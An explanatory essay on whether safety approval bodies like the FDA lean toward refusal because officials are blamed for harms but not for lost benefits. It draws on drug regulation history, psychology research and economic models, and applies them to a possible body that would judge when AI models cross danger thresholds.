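# Are independent safety approval bodies too cautious? Blame, delay and the case of AI thresholds

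## What does a safety approval body decide, and how can it be wrong?

A safety approval body is an organisation whose permission a company needs before it may sell a product or begin an activity. Aviation and nuclear regulators are examples, but most writing on the subject concerns the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. An approval body can err by approving something that hurts people or by holding back something that would have helped them. Since at least the 1970s, critics have argued that the FDA holds back too much. They say Congress and the newspapers punish its officials for a drug that kills, but hardly ever for a drug that arrives late. If an independent body had to decide when an artificial intelligence (AI) model has become dangerous, its officials might face the same lopsided blame and declare models dangerous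 too often.

### Approval before sale

The first federal drug law, passed in 1906, did not require companies to show the government anything before selling a medicine. Officials who thought a label was false had to prove it, and if the label falsely claimed a cure, they also had to prove intent to defraud. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) describes a former shirt salesman who sold an extract of horsetail weed as a diabetes treatment. The government took him to court with the death certificates of diabetics who had taken the extract, but the jury found in his favor.

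A bill to replace the law had been pending in Congress since 1933. In 1937, a Tennessee company began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of an early drug against infections. The liquid contained a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and 107 people died, many of them children. The following year, Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before selling it.

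Under the 1938 act, though, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA intervened, so a reviewer who ran out of time had in practice approved it.

That rule still applied when thalidomide reached the agency. Thalidomide was a sedative from the German firm Chemie Grünenthal, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Companies sold it in 46 countries, according to *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis*, and advertised it as completely safe. In September 1960 the American licensee, Merrell, applied to the FDA to sell it. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician it had just hired. Her supervisors expected a sleeping pill to be an easy first review.

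*Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), a history from the Washington public broadcaster WETA, describes what Kelsey and two colleagues found in Merrell's thalidomide application: bad translations from the German, gaps in the account of the drug's composition, no data on long-term use, and doctors' reports that were closer to testimonials than to clinical studies. Kelsey asked Merrell for more data every 60 days, so the application never took effect.

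Kelsey had no sign of birth defects when she delayed the drug's approval. Edgar and Rothman (1990), in *New Rules for New Drugs*, attribute her delay to reports of nerve damage in patients, but by WETA's account she read the first such report in early 1961, after she had already asked Merrell for better evidence. She thought the drug was unproven rather than dangerous, and its withdrawal from European markets in November 1961 surprised her. By then doctors abroad had linked it to babies whose hands grew directly from their shoulders. Nobody knows how many children it harmed, but *Long-term follow-up of thalidomide embryopathy* gives estimates of more than 10,000 worldwide. The FDA found 17 cases in the United States, where Merrell had distributed the unapproved drug to nearly 20,000 patients through doctors who were supposedly testing it. Edgar and Rothman write that 624 of those patients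 were reported as pregnant.

The near miss changed the law. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on drug prices and on the weak science behind many medicines, without much prospect of a new statute. After thalidomide, both houses passed his bill unanimously, and the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of October 1962 did two things that matter here:

- The FDA now had to say yes before a company could sell a new drug. Silence no longer counted as consent.
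- Companies had to prove that a drug worked, through "adequate and well-controlled" studies, as well as that it was safe.

The demand for proof of effectiveness had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative, as critics of the FDA still point out, but there were other reasons for it. When the agency reviewed the drugs it had allowed onto the market between 1938 and 1962, it judged about a third of them ineffective, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. An ineffective drug can also do harm by taking the place of one that works, which is why, even before 1962, the agency sometimes demanded proof of effectiveness for drugs against deadly diseases when an effective treatment already existed.

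Today the FDA usually requires at least two well-controlled trials in patients with the disease, each with several hundred to 3,000 people, before it approves a drug.

### What makes such a body independent

Independence here means insulation from the applicant and from day-to-day politics, and it comes in degrees. Kelsey was well insulated from the applicant. Merrell's staff telephoned her constantly, visited her office and complained to her superiors that she was being petty and obstinate, but her superiors backed her. She said she understood the company's frustration, "but the responsibility for releasing a drug is ours, not theirs." The separation is not complete, because drug companies have paid fees since 1992 that help fund the reviews.

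Insulation from politics is weaker. The FDA belongs to the health department, and the president chooses its commissioner, subject to a Senate vote. *After the White House pulls its nominee to lead the FDA* (Lupkin, 2026) reports that the White House withdrew its nominee, Heidi Overton, just before a key vote in November 2026. Two weeks later the acting commissioner was also leaving, and the department named Sara Brenner to replace him, according to *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026). *FDA turmoil* (2026), a commentary in Newsday, accuses the administration of tying certain drug approvals to political considerations. That is opinion, but a change of leadership could at least be a way to apply such pressure.

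American lawyers have used "independent agency" in a narrower sense, for a body whose heads the president could dismiss only for cause, such as neglect of duty. The FDA never had that protection. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the protection for the Federal Trade Commission, overruling a 1935 precedent, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. The ruling puts the same protection in doubt at many other agencies, though the Federal Reserve keeps its independence for now, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). A new federal safety body would probably need a source of independence other than job security for its heads.

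### Approval bodies and threshold bodies

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a regulator's power to make a firm test its product, combined with the power to decide from the results whether the firm may go on to the next stage, such as putting the product on sale. Firms test carefully because they need permission, and their tests give the regulator the evidence to judge the product.

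A threshold body has the narrower job of deciding only whether a given AI model has reached a level of danger that somebody else has already described. That might be a legislature or the AI companies themselves, and they have also agreed on what should happen if a model reaches that level. The level might be the ability to give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon, and the response might be tighter safeguards or a halt to release.

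An approval body weighs benefits against risks in each case, whereas a threshold body applies a threshold in which other people have already weighed them. The two also differ in what happens before they act. Since 1962, a new drug has had to stay off the market until the FDA acts, but an AI model can proceed until the threshold body acts, unless the rules provide for a pause while it deliberates. In this respect, a threshold body is more like the FDA of 1938 than the FDA of today.

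The narrower job still requires judgement. Tests of a model can be ambiguous, as Merrell's file was, and the officials must decide how sure they need to be.

### The two errors

Both kinds of body can be wrong in two ways. A *permissive error* is allowing something that does more harm than good, or failing to declare that a model has crossed a danger threshold when it has. A *restrictive error* is refusing or delaying something that would do more good than harm, or declaring that a model has crossed a threshold when it hasn't.

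| | Harmful product, or model past the danger threshold | Beneficial product, or model short of the danger threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Body allows it, or declares nothing | Permissive error | Correct |
| Body refuses or delays it, or declares the threshold crossed | Correct | Restrictive error |

Here, an "error" is a decision that turns out to be wrong, even if the official who made it weighed the evidence perfectly. A sensible person who carries an umbrella on a day that stays dry has made an error in this sense.

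Much of the literature calls these errors "type I" and "type II", terms from statistics, but writers disagree about which is which, even though most of them make the same complaint about the FDA. A Cato Institute article on the FDA, the web essay *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, and Edgar and Rothman use type I for permitting something bad and type II for blocking something good. The labels are reversed in Viscusi and Zeckhauser's *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (2015), Walter Williams's *FDA Policies Kill* (2018), and the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Tensions within the FDA*, where type I means failing to approve a good drug and type II means approving an unsafe one.

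A type I error means rejecting a starting assumption (the "null hypothesis") that is true, so which mistake counts as type I depends on the assumption. If the assumption is that a drug does not work, the type I error is approving a useless drug. If the assumption is that a drug is safe, the type I error is banning a safe one, which is how a teaching page from the science-education publisher JoVE presents it. A test for danger in an AI model would normally start from the assumption that the model is not dangerous, so a false alarm would be a type I error. A reader who had learned the terms from the Cato article would think "type I" meant a missed danger instead. "Permissive" and "restrictive" keep their meaning whatever the starting assumption.

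### When refusing is right

How likely does harm have to be before a body should refuse? Suppose a permissive error causes a loss of *H* and a restrictive error causes a loss of *B*, measured in the same units, such as lives or money. Let *p* be the probability, on the available evidence, that the product does more harm than good.

If the body approves, it loses *H* with probability *p*, so its expected loss is *pH*. If it refuses, it loses *B* whenever the product would have been beneficial, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*B*. Refusing is the better choice when

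*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*.

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*B* + *H*) > *B*, and therefore

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

The right-hand side is the *decision threshold*, the probability of harm above which the body should say no. A threshold body also applies a separate danger threshold, which describes what a model can do. The decision threshold is how sure officials must be that the model can do it before they say no.

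If *H* = 100 and *B* = 5, letting a harmful product through is twenty times as bad as holding back a good one. The decision threshold is 5/105, or about 4.8%. A body with those stakes should refuse a product that is 90% likely to be fine, because the 10% chance of harm is above the threshold.

Refusing applications can be the better policy even when most of the products are good. Imagine 1,000 applications, each with a 10% chance of being harmful. If the body approves them all, about 100 products do harm, at a loss of 100 each, or 10,000 in total. If it refuses them all, it holds back about 900 good products worth 5 each, a loss of 4,500. Refusing loses less than half as much, even though about nine in ten refusals are restrictive errors, which gives critics many examples to cite.

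So a long list of good products that a body turned down does not show that the body is too cautious. Caution means refusing when harm is possible but unlikely. *Over-caution* means refusing or delaying more than would minimise the total expected loss, which in this simple model means refusing when the probability of harm is below *B*/(*B* + *H*). If each application in the example had only a 2% chance of being harmful, the expected loss would be about 2,000 from approving all 1,000 and about 4,900 from refusing them all. A body that still refused them all would be over-cautious, and the excess loss of 2,900 measures by how much.

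When Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide, she had no strong reason to think it harmful. Other sedatives were already available, which limited *B*, but doctors believed thalidomide was far safer than the older phenobarbital, so *B* was still greater than zero. If the drug had turned out to be harmless, her refusal would have been a restrictive error, but it could still have been the right decision given what she knew.

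A body can also make too few permissive errors. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* is a one-sided polemic against the agency, but it is right that patients would be better off if faster approval led to hundreds of extra deaths from bad drugs but saved thousands of people through good ones. Neither the number of harmful drugs approved nor the number of good drugs kept out shows, on its own, whether the balance is right.

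The model leaves out two options. Officials can often ask for more data, as Kelsey did. *B* is then only the loss from the delay, though a delay of years for a drug against a fatal disease may be almost as bad as a refusal. Officials can also withdraw a drug after approving it, which lowers *H* if they notice the harm in time and it is not permanent.

The formula above also takes *H* and *B* as given, and people disagree about them in ways that no trial can settle. Viscusi and Zeckhauser use *w* for the weight that someone puts on a death caused by a drug, relative to a death that the drug would have prevented. A patient with a *w* of 1.5 would only just accept a drug with a 15% chance of saving him and a 10% chance of killing him. Viscusi and Zeckhauser prefer a *w* of 1, which maximises the chance of staying alive. In the formula, *w* multiplies *H*. With equal stakes on both sides, raising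 *w* from 1 to 1.5 lowers the decision threshold from 50% to 40%, even without any fear of blame. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a drug, including a 45% chance that it does more harm than good, and still disagree about whether refusing it was over-cautious.

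## Why might officials be blamed for harms but not for lost benefits?

In January 1973 the economist Milton Friedman argued in his *Newsweek* column that the government should abolish the FDA. Reason's *Trends* (1973) gives the column's title as "Frustrating Drug Advancement". Friedman explained his reasons at more length in *Free to Choose* (1980), written with his wife Rose. American Experiment's *Milton Friedman on the FDA* reprints the passage.

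Friedman asked readers to imagine being the official who decides on a new drug. If the official approves another thalidomide, their name will be on the front page of every newspaper. If they refuse a drug that would have saved many lives, "who will know it?" The company will complain, and people will dismiss it as greedy. The patients who might have lived will be dead, and their families won't know that an official's caution played a part. As evidence, Friedman contrasted the gold medal that President Kennedy gave Frances Kelsey with the abuse directed at the companies that had sold thalidomide in Europe. The comparison is odd because it is between an official and companies, rather than between two officials, one of whom had approved the drug.

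Many readers of the column wrote to say that the FDA needed reform rather than abolition. Friedman replied in a second column, "Barking Cats", that they might as well ask for a cat that barked. He thought many FDA officials were able and devoted, but that the pressures on an agency determine what it does, so better staff would behave in much the same way. Decades later, in an interview that Econlib quoted in 2004, he was still arguing that an official who approves a harmful drug will lose his job, while nothing happens to one who turns down a drug that might have saved millions.

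The argument has four steps:

1. Doctors can usually identify the people a bad drug has hurt, and anyone can find out who approved it. Hardly anyone can identify the people who died because officials refused a good drug.
2. Journalists, legislators and courts respond to victims they can identify.
3. Officials care about their careers and about their agency's reputation.
4. Officials therefore lean towards refusal and delay.

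The first two steps together produce *asymmetric blame*, meaning officials suffer more for a permissive error than for a restrictive error of the same size. In the last two steps, that blame influences their decisions.

### Victims nobody can name

*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* uses an invented boy, Tommy, to show that harm from a drug is easier to see than harm from not having it. If a new drug makes Tommy ill, television crews film him in hospital, and if he dies they interview his parents. If he dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents and doctor have probably never heard of the drug.

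The same essay also argues that mistaken approvals tend to get corrected. Injured patients complain and sue, doctors investigate, and eventually the drug comes off the market. A mistaken refusal prompts no such response. Viscusi and Zeckhauser point out that if nobody tries the new drug, nobody can know whether patients lost anything by avoiding it.

Injuries are easier to trace to a drug when they are unusual. Thalidomide caused deformities so rare that doctors noticed them. When a drug makes a common illness slightly more common, its victims are as hard to identify as the people who would have benefited from a drug that was refused approval. Viscusi and Zeckhauser mention Avandia, a diabetes drug that the *New York Times* linked in 2010 to 83,000 extra heart attacks. A doctor could not have told whether Avandia caused any particular heart attack, and the drug stayed on sale in the United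 States after it had left the European market.

Some victims of refusal can be identified. Abigail Burroughs had head and neck cancer, and her family tried and failed to get her Erbitux, which the FDA had not yet approved. A group named after her sued for access to such drugs, but in 2007 a federal appeals court ruled that patients had no constitutional right to them.

The first step holds best when a drug has a rare and striking side effect and the patients refused it do not know the drug exists. It would be false if most drug injuries were like those from Avandia, or if most patients refused a drug were like Burroughs.

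### Harm by acting and harm by waiting

Even if the public knew about both groups of victims, people might be angrier about the patients a drug had killed than about the patients it never reached. Psychologists call this *omission bias*, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm allowed by doing nothing.

The best-known evidence comes from Ritov and Baron's *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990). They asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. People then gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Someone who cared only about the child's survival would accept any rate below 10 in 10,000. Most people gave a number well below 9, and their average was about 5. Some would accept no risk from the vaccine at all.

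*Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) describes a variant in which the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would have killed anyway. Reluctance to vaccinate then fell sharply. So people seem to object partly to saving some children by causing the deaths of others who would have lived. Drug approval often involves the same trade-off, because the patients who die of a side effect may not be the ones the drug would have saved.

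It is less clear whether any of this carries over to real decisions. Asch, Baron and colleagues, in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, sent a survey to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had printed articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Respondents who showed omission bias were more likely to resist vaccinating their own children. But readers of a magazine that debates vaccines are not typical. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, also questioned whether the vaccination studies had found a bias towards omission. Critics have complained that people bring fixed beliefs to questions about vaccines, and that asking people to choose between vaccinating and not vaccinating would be a better test than asking for the maximum risk they would tolerate.

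In 1991, Spranca, Minsk and Baron asked 33 people to judge a story about John, who is about to play a tennis final against Ivan Lendl, a much stronger player who is allergic to cayenne pepper. In one ending, John recommends a salad dressing that he knows contains cayenne. In another, Lendl orders the dressing himself and John says nothing. Ten people thought John behaved worse when he recommended the dressing, and the other 23 saw no difference.

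Jamison, Yay and Feldman (*Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, 2020) repeated the experiment with 313 Americans, using this story and another about a witness to a car accident. Each person saw only one ending of a story, so nobody could compare acting with staying silent. People still rated the harmful act as more immoral than staying silent, by a little under half a standard deviation, and judged the person to be more responsible when they had acted.

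The average effect across the literature is about the same size. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) combined 21 samples and found an effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. This means that if one random person judges the act and another judges the omission, the first will be harsher about 62% of the time. The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame, which are more relevant here, than for people's own decisions. There were some signs of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller.

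However, omission bias favours refusal only when the law makes refusal the default. In earlier experiments that Baron and Ritov summarise, people usually preferred to keep things as they were, but when that required an action, they preferred to let things change. If the FDA does nothing now, a drug stays off the market. Under the 1938 act, inaction let the drug through, so omission bias would have made the mistake of letting a harmful drug through easier to excuse.

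### One girl and many children

Critics of the FDA could also draw on a second psychological finding, the *identifiable victim effect*, which is the tendency to help a particular person more readily than an unknown member of a group. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid 121 people in a university student center five dollars each to fill in a survey about technology, then gave them each a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Some letters had facts about hunger in Africa, and others had a photograph and short description of one little girl. People gave an average of $2.83 after reading about the girl and $1.17 after reading the facts.

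Half the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. In this group, gifts for the girl fell to $1.36, while gifts in response to the facts barely changed, at $1.26. If the same held for drugs, teaching people about the unseen victims of delay might make them less angry about side effects without making them care more about delay.

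Even very little information about a person seemed to affect how others responded. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, found that people gave more towards a house for a needy family when the charity had already selected the family than when it had yet to do so, although they were told nothing about the family in either case. The same researchers later found that people were angrier at wrongdoers singled out in this way, which could matter to an official whose name is on an approval.

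These results have not replicated well. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that Maier and colleagues repeated the comparison between the girl and the statistics in a larger study and found no effect. Whether the victim was identifiable accounted for about 6% of the variation in donations in the original experiment, but an estimated 0% in the replication, with an upper limit of 0.3%. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) repeated a different classic experiment with 2,003 people and did not find the effect either. Across 41 earlier studies, the average effect was already small, a correlation of about 0.05, and it appeared mainly when the victim was a single photographed child living in poverty.

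This weakens the story about Tommy less than it might seem to. In the charity experiments, everyone knew that the hungry children existed. But often nobody knows that a refusal harmed its victims, so they cannot testify to Congress or hire a lawyer, however sympathetic the public would be. The second step can therefore hold without the identifiable victim effect, if journalists and legislators need a witness before they can tell a story.

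The courts support this argument indirectly, because FDA reviewers are immune from lawsuits for negligence and an injured patient sues the company instead. Baron and Ritov note that American law held companies liable for harm from well-made compulsory vaccines, but not for harm from failing to produce a vaccine. Companies can also find it hard to challenge a refusal in court. Vincent Kleinfeld, a lawyer who had worked both for the government and in private practice, said in 1970 that when the FDA warned of danger, not one judge in a hundred would rule against it. He was expressing frustration from "very bitter experience", not reporting a measured rate.

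We can test the second step directly by comparing how the press and Congress respond to deaths from delay and deaths from side effects when both are well documented. If a delay that killed a hundred people led to as many hearings and dismissals as a side effect that killed a hundred, the step would be wrong.

### From public anger to a refusal

The political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians try harder to avoid blame for unpopular actions than to claim credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. This could explain why a legislator would hold a hearing about a harmful drug but ignore a delayed one. Weaver also described the tactic of passing the buck, or making somebody else take the decision. Congress can leave each drug to the FDA and then question the FDA when a drug causes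 harm.

Weaver's theory fits the chair of a congressional committee better than it fits a drug reviewer, who never faces the voters. Reviewers also have unusually secure jobs. Henry Miller, a physician who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994, complained in an article for the Hoover Institution that it was virtually impossible to remove even incompetent civil servants. Friedman claimed that an official who approves a bad drug will lose his job. That is probably wrong for most reviewers, who instead have to fear humiliation and a stalled career, though a commissioner has much less protection.

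Miller's story is the most quoted evidence that this is enough. In the early 1980s he led the team reviewing human insulin, the first drug made with gene-splicing. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign. If anything went wrong, he said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly." Miller waited until the supervisor went on vacation and persuaded the supervisor's boss to sign.

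This is one insider's recollection, which Miller published nearly two decades later in an article arguing that private organisations should take over much of the FDA's work. He does not name the supervisor, who may have remembered it differently. Also, although one official in the story was afraid to approve the drug quickly, another, who was more senior and had more to lose if it went wrong, approved it.

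Miller also admits that fear of criticism can make officials less cautious. He writes that when AIDS patients organised and publicised the FDA's delays, officials sped up some approvals to avoid "a thrashing on the evening news for foot-dragging". On this account, officials respond to whoever can embarrass them, so they lean towards refusal only while the people it harms stay quiet.

The third step would fail if public criticism did not trouble officials because they cared much more about patients than about their own standing. Even if criticism did trouble them, they might set it aside when making decisions. A researcher could test the fourth step by comparing officials whose names were public with officials who decided anonymously. If both groups refused the same drugs, fear of blame would not explain the refusals.

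### Whose bias is it?

People who make this argument often fail to separate three claims. The public may weigh deaths from a drug more heavily than deaths from its absence. Officials may weigh the two equally but expect more blame for deaths from the drug. Or officials may themselves feel that killing a patient is worse than failing to save one, and would refuse approval even if they faced no blame. Viscusi and Zeckhauser think all three play a part. They argue that biases enter policy through public pressure and through regulators and legislators, who are "human and subject to behavioral biases", and that the wish to avoid blame makes the problem worse.

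The difference matters when designing an independent body, because insulating officials from Congress and the newspapers would weaken the incentive but not change the officials' own feelings. The public's view is harder to classify because it may not be a mistake. If patients think a death caused by a drug is worse than a death that an unapproved drug would have prevented, an official who ignores them is overruling the people the agency exists to protect. Viscusi and Zeckhauser see this difficulty, but they reply that an agency that defers to the public's view will, over the years, approve some drugs that are more dangerous than drugs it rejects.

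An experiment with 91 state judges shows how hard it is to tell a person's own bias from fear of the consequences. Viscusi asked the judges to imagine running a drug company that had to choose between two versions of a drug used in medical scans. The old version killed one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new version was one in 150,000, but some scientists thought the risk was zero and others thought it could be as high as one in 50,000. Although the new version was safer on average, 57% of the judges chose the old one. The main reason they gave was that the uncertain drug would expose the company to greater liability if a patient died, though the choice itself looks like a plain dislike of uncertainty.

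In the early 1980s Viscusi and Zeckhauser ran a training course for FDA officials and asked them why they were reluctant to act on their own best estimate of an uncertain risk. Most answered that they did not want to be responsible for the next thalidomide. That answer could reflect fear of being blamed at a congressional hearing or concern for the children who would be harmed.

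## How does fear of blame change the point at which a regulator says no?

The decision threshold *B*/(*B* + *H*) assumes that officials count a lost benefit at its full value. Suppose instead that an official feels only a fraction *b* of it, because the patients who miss out never complain, but feels all of the harm from a bad approval. Approving still costs the official *pH* on average, but refusing now costs only (1 − *p*)*bB*. The official refuses when

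*pH* > (1 − *p*)*bB*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *bB* / (*bB* + *H*).

If *b* is 1, this is the original formula. With the earlier stakes of *H* = 100 and *B* = 5, setting *b* to 0.2 makes *bB* equal to 1 and lowers the threshold from 4.8% (5/105) to 1.0% (1/101). Take a drug with a 3% chance of doing more harm than good. Approving it has an expected loss of 3 and refusing it has an expected loss of 4.85, so it should go on sale. But the official refuses it, because he or she feels only a fifth of the loss from refusing, or 0.97, which is less than 3.

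An official who didn't fear blame but sincerely believed the harm was five times as bad would have the same threshold, so we can't infer the motive from decisions alone.

### What the lower threshold costs

A blame-driven body and an unbiased one disagree only about products whose probability of harm lies between their two thresholds, so the effect of the bias depends on how many products fall in that range. Suppose the probability of harm is spread evenly between 0 and 10%. The unbiased body, with a threshold of 4.8%, refuses 52% of products, while the blame-driven body, with a threshold of 1.0%, refuses 90%.

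The unbiased body approves 47.6% of products. Their average probability of harm is 2.4%, so each has an expected loss of about 2.4, which adds 1.13 to the average loss over all cases. The products it refuses have an average probability of harm of 7.4%, so each refusal has an expected loss of 5 × 0.926, or about 4.6, which adds another 2.43. The average loss is therefore 3.56 per case.

The blame-driven body approves few products, and those are very safe, so its approvals add only 0.05 to the average loss per case. Its refusals lose about 4.7 each and make up 90% of cases, which adds 4.26. The total is 4.31, about a fifth more than the unbiased body's. Fear of blame almost eliminates the losses from harmful approvals, reducing them by 1.08 per case, but it increases the losses from refusals by 1.83.

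Other spreads give very different results:

| Probability of harm | Refused by unbiased body | Refused when *b* = 0.2 | Loss per case, unbiased | Loss per case, *b* = 0.2 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly from 0 to 50% | 90% | 98% | 3.51 | 3.66 | 4% |
| Evenly from 0 to 10% | 52% | 90% | 3.56 | 4.31 | 21% |
| Evenly from 0 to 5% | 5% | 80% | 2.49 | 3.99 | 60% |
| 2% for every product | 0% | 100% | 2.00 | 4.90 | 145% |

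When many products are clearly dangerous, fear of blame changes few decisions. It does the most damage when nearly all the products are worth approving but slightly too risky for a blame-driven body. In the worst case, where every product is just above that body's 1.0% threshold, it loses five times as much as an unbiased one.

A body's refusal rate doesn't reveal *b*. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) cites a government estimate that the FDA rejected 40% to 50% of new drug applications. An unbiased body would refuse about that many if the probability of harm ranged from 0 to 10% across applications, and a blame-driven body would refuse about as many if the range were only 0 to 2%.

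### Waiting for more evidence

To allow for waiting, which the formula leaves out, Carpenter modelled approval as a choice of when to stop gathering evidence.

In his model, each drug has a true level of danger, the number of people it would harm in a given period. The agency doesn't know this number, so it starts with a guess based on drugs in general and then watches trials, whose results are partly luck. Its estimate is an average of the guess and the trial data. As the data accumulate, they count for more and the agency becomes more certain. Suppose the agency expects 10 injuries a year and gives that guess the same weight as one year of trials. If the trials show six injuries a year, its estimate is (10 + 6)/2 = 8 after one year and (10 + 18)/4 = 7 after three.

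The agency weighs the danger against *A*, its political gain from approving the drug. *A* is larger when more people have the disease, when more people lobby for them, and when no other treatment exists. Multiplying *A* by the agency's discount rate, δ, which measures its impatience, converts this one-off gain into a yearly amount that the agency can compare with yearly injuries. If the agency knew each drug's true danger, it would approve any drug whose danger was below δ*A*.

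Say δ*A* is 8.5. An official who only compared the two numbers would approve the drug after a year, when the estimated danger was 8. Carpenter's agency might not, because the estimate could still be wrong and the agency can't take the approval back. It sets a boundary below 8.5 and approves the drug only when the estimate falls to that boundary. As the agency learns more, waiting becomes less valuable and the boundary rises towards 8.5. Stronger pressure to approve also raises the boundary, so approval comes sooner. For some drugs the estimate never falls to the boundary, and the agency in effect rejects them without issuing a refusal.

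In Carpenter's model, the agency is neutral about risk but still benefits from waiting, because another month of data might prevent a mistake. So delay alone isn't a sign of over-caution. Fear of blame enters the model through the assumption that approval is irreversible. The FDA can withdraw a drug, but Carpenter assumes that withdrawal doesn't restore the agency's reputation, because it shows everyone that the approval was a mistake. An agency that cared only about patients would count withdrawal as a partial remedy, and would presumably not wait as long.

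The political gain from approving a drug also differs from the medical gain. Carpenter assumes that patients who already have a tolerable treatment stop pressing for another. If the first drug for a disease cures half the patients, a second drug that could cure 90% of them would help only 45% of the original group, because the others no longer need it. Leaving aside drugs still in development, the agency would gain less from approving the second drug and would take longer over it, even though it was much better. In support, Carpenter points out that AIDS activists went to the FDA's headquarters when they wanted a new drug approved, but to the New York Stock Exchange when they objected to the price of an existing one, so they blamed the agency for the lack of a drug but not for high prices.

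The model also predicts faster approvals for companies that have submitted many drugs before. The agency starts with less uncertainty because it knows them better, and this can outweigh a somewhat poor safety record. Large companies would therefore have an advantage even if they had no influence over the agency.

### When the company knows more

Carpenter assumed that applications arrive at a steady rate whatever the agency does. But companies choose what to submit, and they often know things about a drug that the agency doesn't. Carpenter and Ting modeled this information advantage in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007).

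In the model, a company has either a promising product or a weak one, and only the company knows which. It can run up to two tests, which the regulator sees, before submitting the product or giving up. A promising product meets the regulator's standard after one successful test, but a weak one needs two. If the regulator always approved products with one success, companies would submit weak ones too, but if it always refused them, it would lose the promising ones. When weak products are common enough, the regulator ends up approving some products with one success and refusing others, without knowing which are promising.

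In Carpenter and Ting's model, the regulator makes both permissive and restrictive errors even without the threat of blame. It would make neither if it knew what the company knew and could run the tests itself. The model can represent fear of a safety disaster as a higher standard for approval, which leads to more restrictive errors and fewer permissive ones. But the model counts errors against the regulator's own standard, so it can't show whether that standard is too strict.

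It does predict which errors the regulator makes with small and large companies. After short testing, the regulator is suspicious of small companies, because the expense of another test tempts them to submit weak products early. It refuses more of their products, including good ones, and more of its wrongful approvals go to large companies. After long testing, the pattern reverses. A small company that has paid for expensive tests has shown confidence in its product, so the regulator trusts it more, sometimes wrongly.

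Carpenter and Ting tested these predictions on FDA decisions, but only for permissive errors. For 196 drugs approved between 1976 and 1985, they treated serious label changes after approval as a sign of error. For 1,071 more recent drugs, they checked whether other rich countries had later withdrawn them. Among larger companies' drugs with long testing, those from more experienced companies had fewer apparent errors in both datasets, as the model predicts. The effect predicted for short testing was statistically significant in only one of the reported subsamples, which contained 18 drugs.

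Neither measure is very direct. A label can change because doctors have learned something that nobody could have known at the time of approval. Restrictive errors are even harder to measure, and Carpenter and Ting left them out partly because it would be almost impossible to identify a good drug that every country had wrongly rejected.

### Who pays for the research

A demanding regulator can also cause a company to abandon a drug before applying. In the model of Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, a company pays for all the research and profits from approval whether or not the drug is good. The regulator represents patients and pays nothing. Both see every result, and the company gives up when approval looks too unlikely to justify the cost of further tests. Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements, which roughly match stages in the history of American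 drug law:

- **One request.** The company decides when to ask, and the regulator must answer on the evidence it has. The company stops testing as soon as the regulator would barely say yes. With *H* = 100 and *B* = 5, that is when the drug is 95.2% likely to be good, which is the plain decision threshold seen from the other side. This resembles the period before 1938.
- **Open-ended requests for data.** The regulator can always ask for more, as it could after 1938. Since the company pays, the regulator holds out for more than 95.2%, and the company gives up sooner on drugs that are doing badly.
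- **A standard fixed in advance.** The regulator commits itself to a standard before the research begins, as the FDA arguably has since 1962. It chooses one that is more lenient than it would insist on later, because this persuades the company to keep testing.

Permissive errors are most common when the company can make only one request and least common when the regulator can keep asking for data. The order is reversed for restrictive errors. If research were free and delay did no harm, a regulator that fixed its standard in advance would make no errors. But whenever research costs money, companies abandon too many good drugs under all three arrangements.

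Henry and Ottaviani conclude that when research is expensive enough, society does best if the company decides when to ask for approval. This result depends on counting the company's profits and research costs as well as the effects on patients. In their basic model, patients alone do at least as well if the regulator sets a standard in advance. The model also assumes that companies can't hide bad results, which Merrell's thalidomide application makes hard to believe.

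Blame plays no part in this model either. The regulator asks for too much evidence because somebody else pays for it. Adding fear of blame would raise the standard further and cause companies to give up on more drugs. A critic who counted only rejected applications would miss those drugs and underestimate the harm.

### When complaints make officials lenient

Lopsided blame can also raise the threshold. If an official feels all of the lost benefits but only a fraction *h* of the harm, the threshold becomes *B*/(*B* + *hH*). With *h* = 0.2 and the same stakes as before, it rises from 4.8% to 20%. If the probability of harm is spread evenly between 0 and 10%, this official approves everything, and the expected loss per case is 5.0, which is 40% more than the unbiased body's. This extra loss is about twice that caused by equally lopsided blame in the cautious direction.

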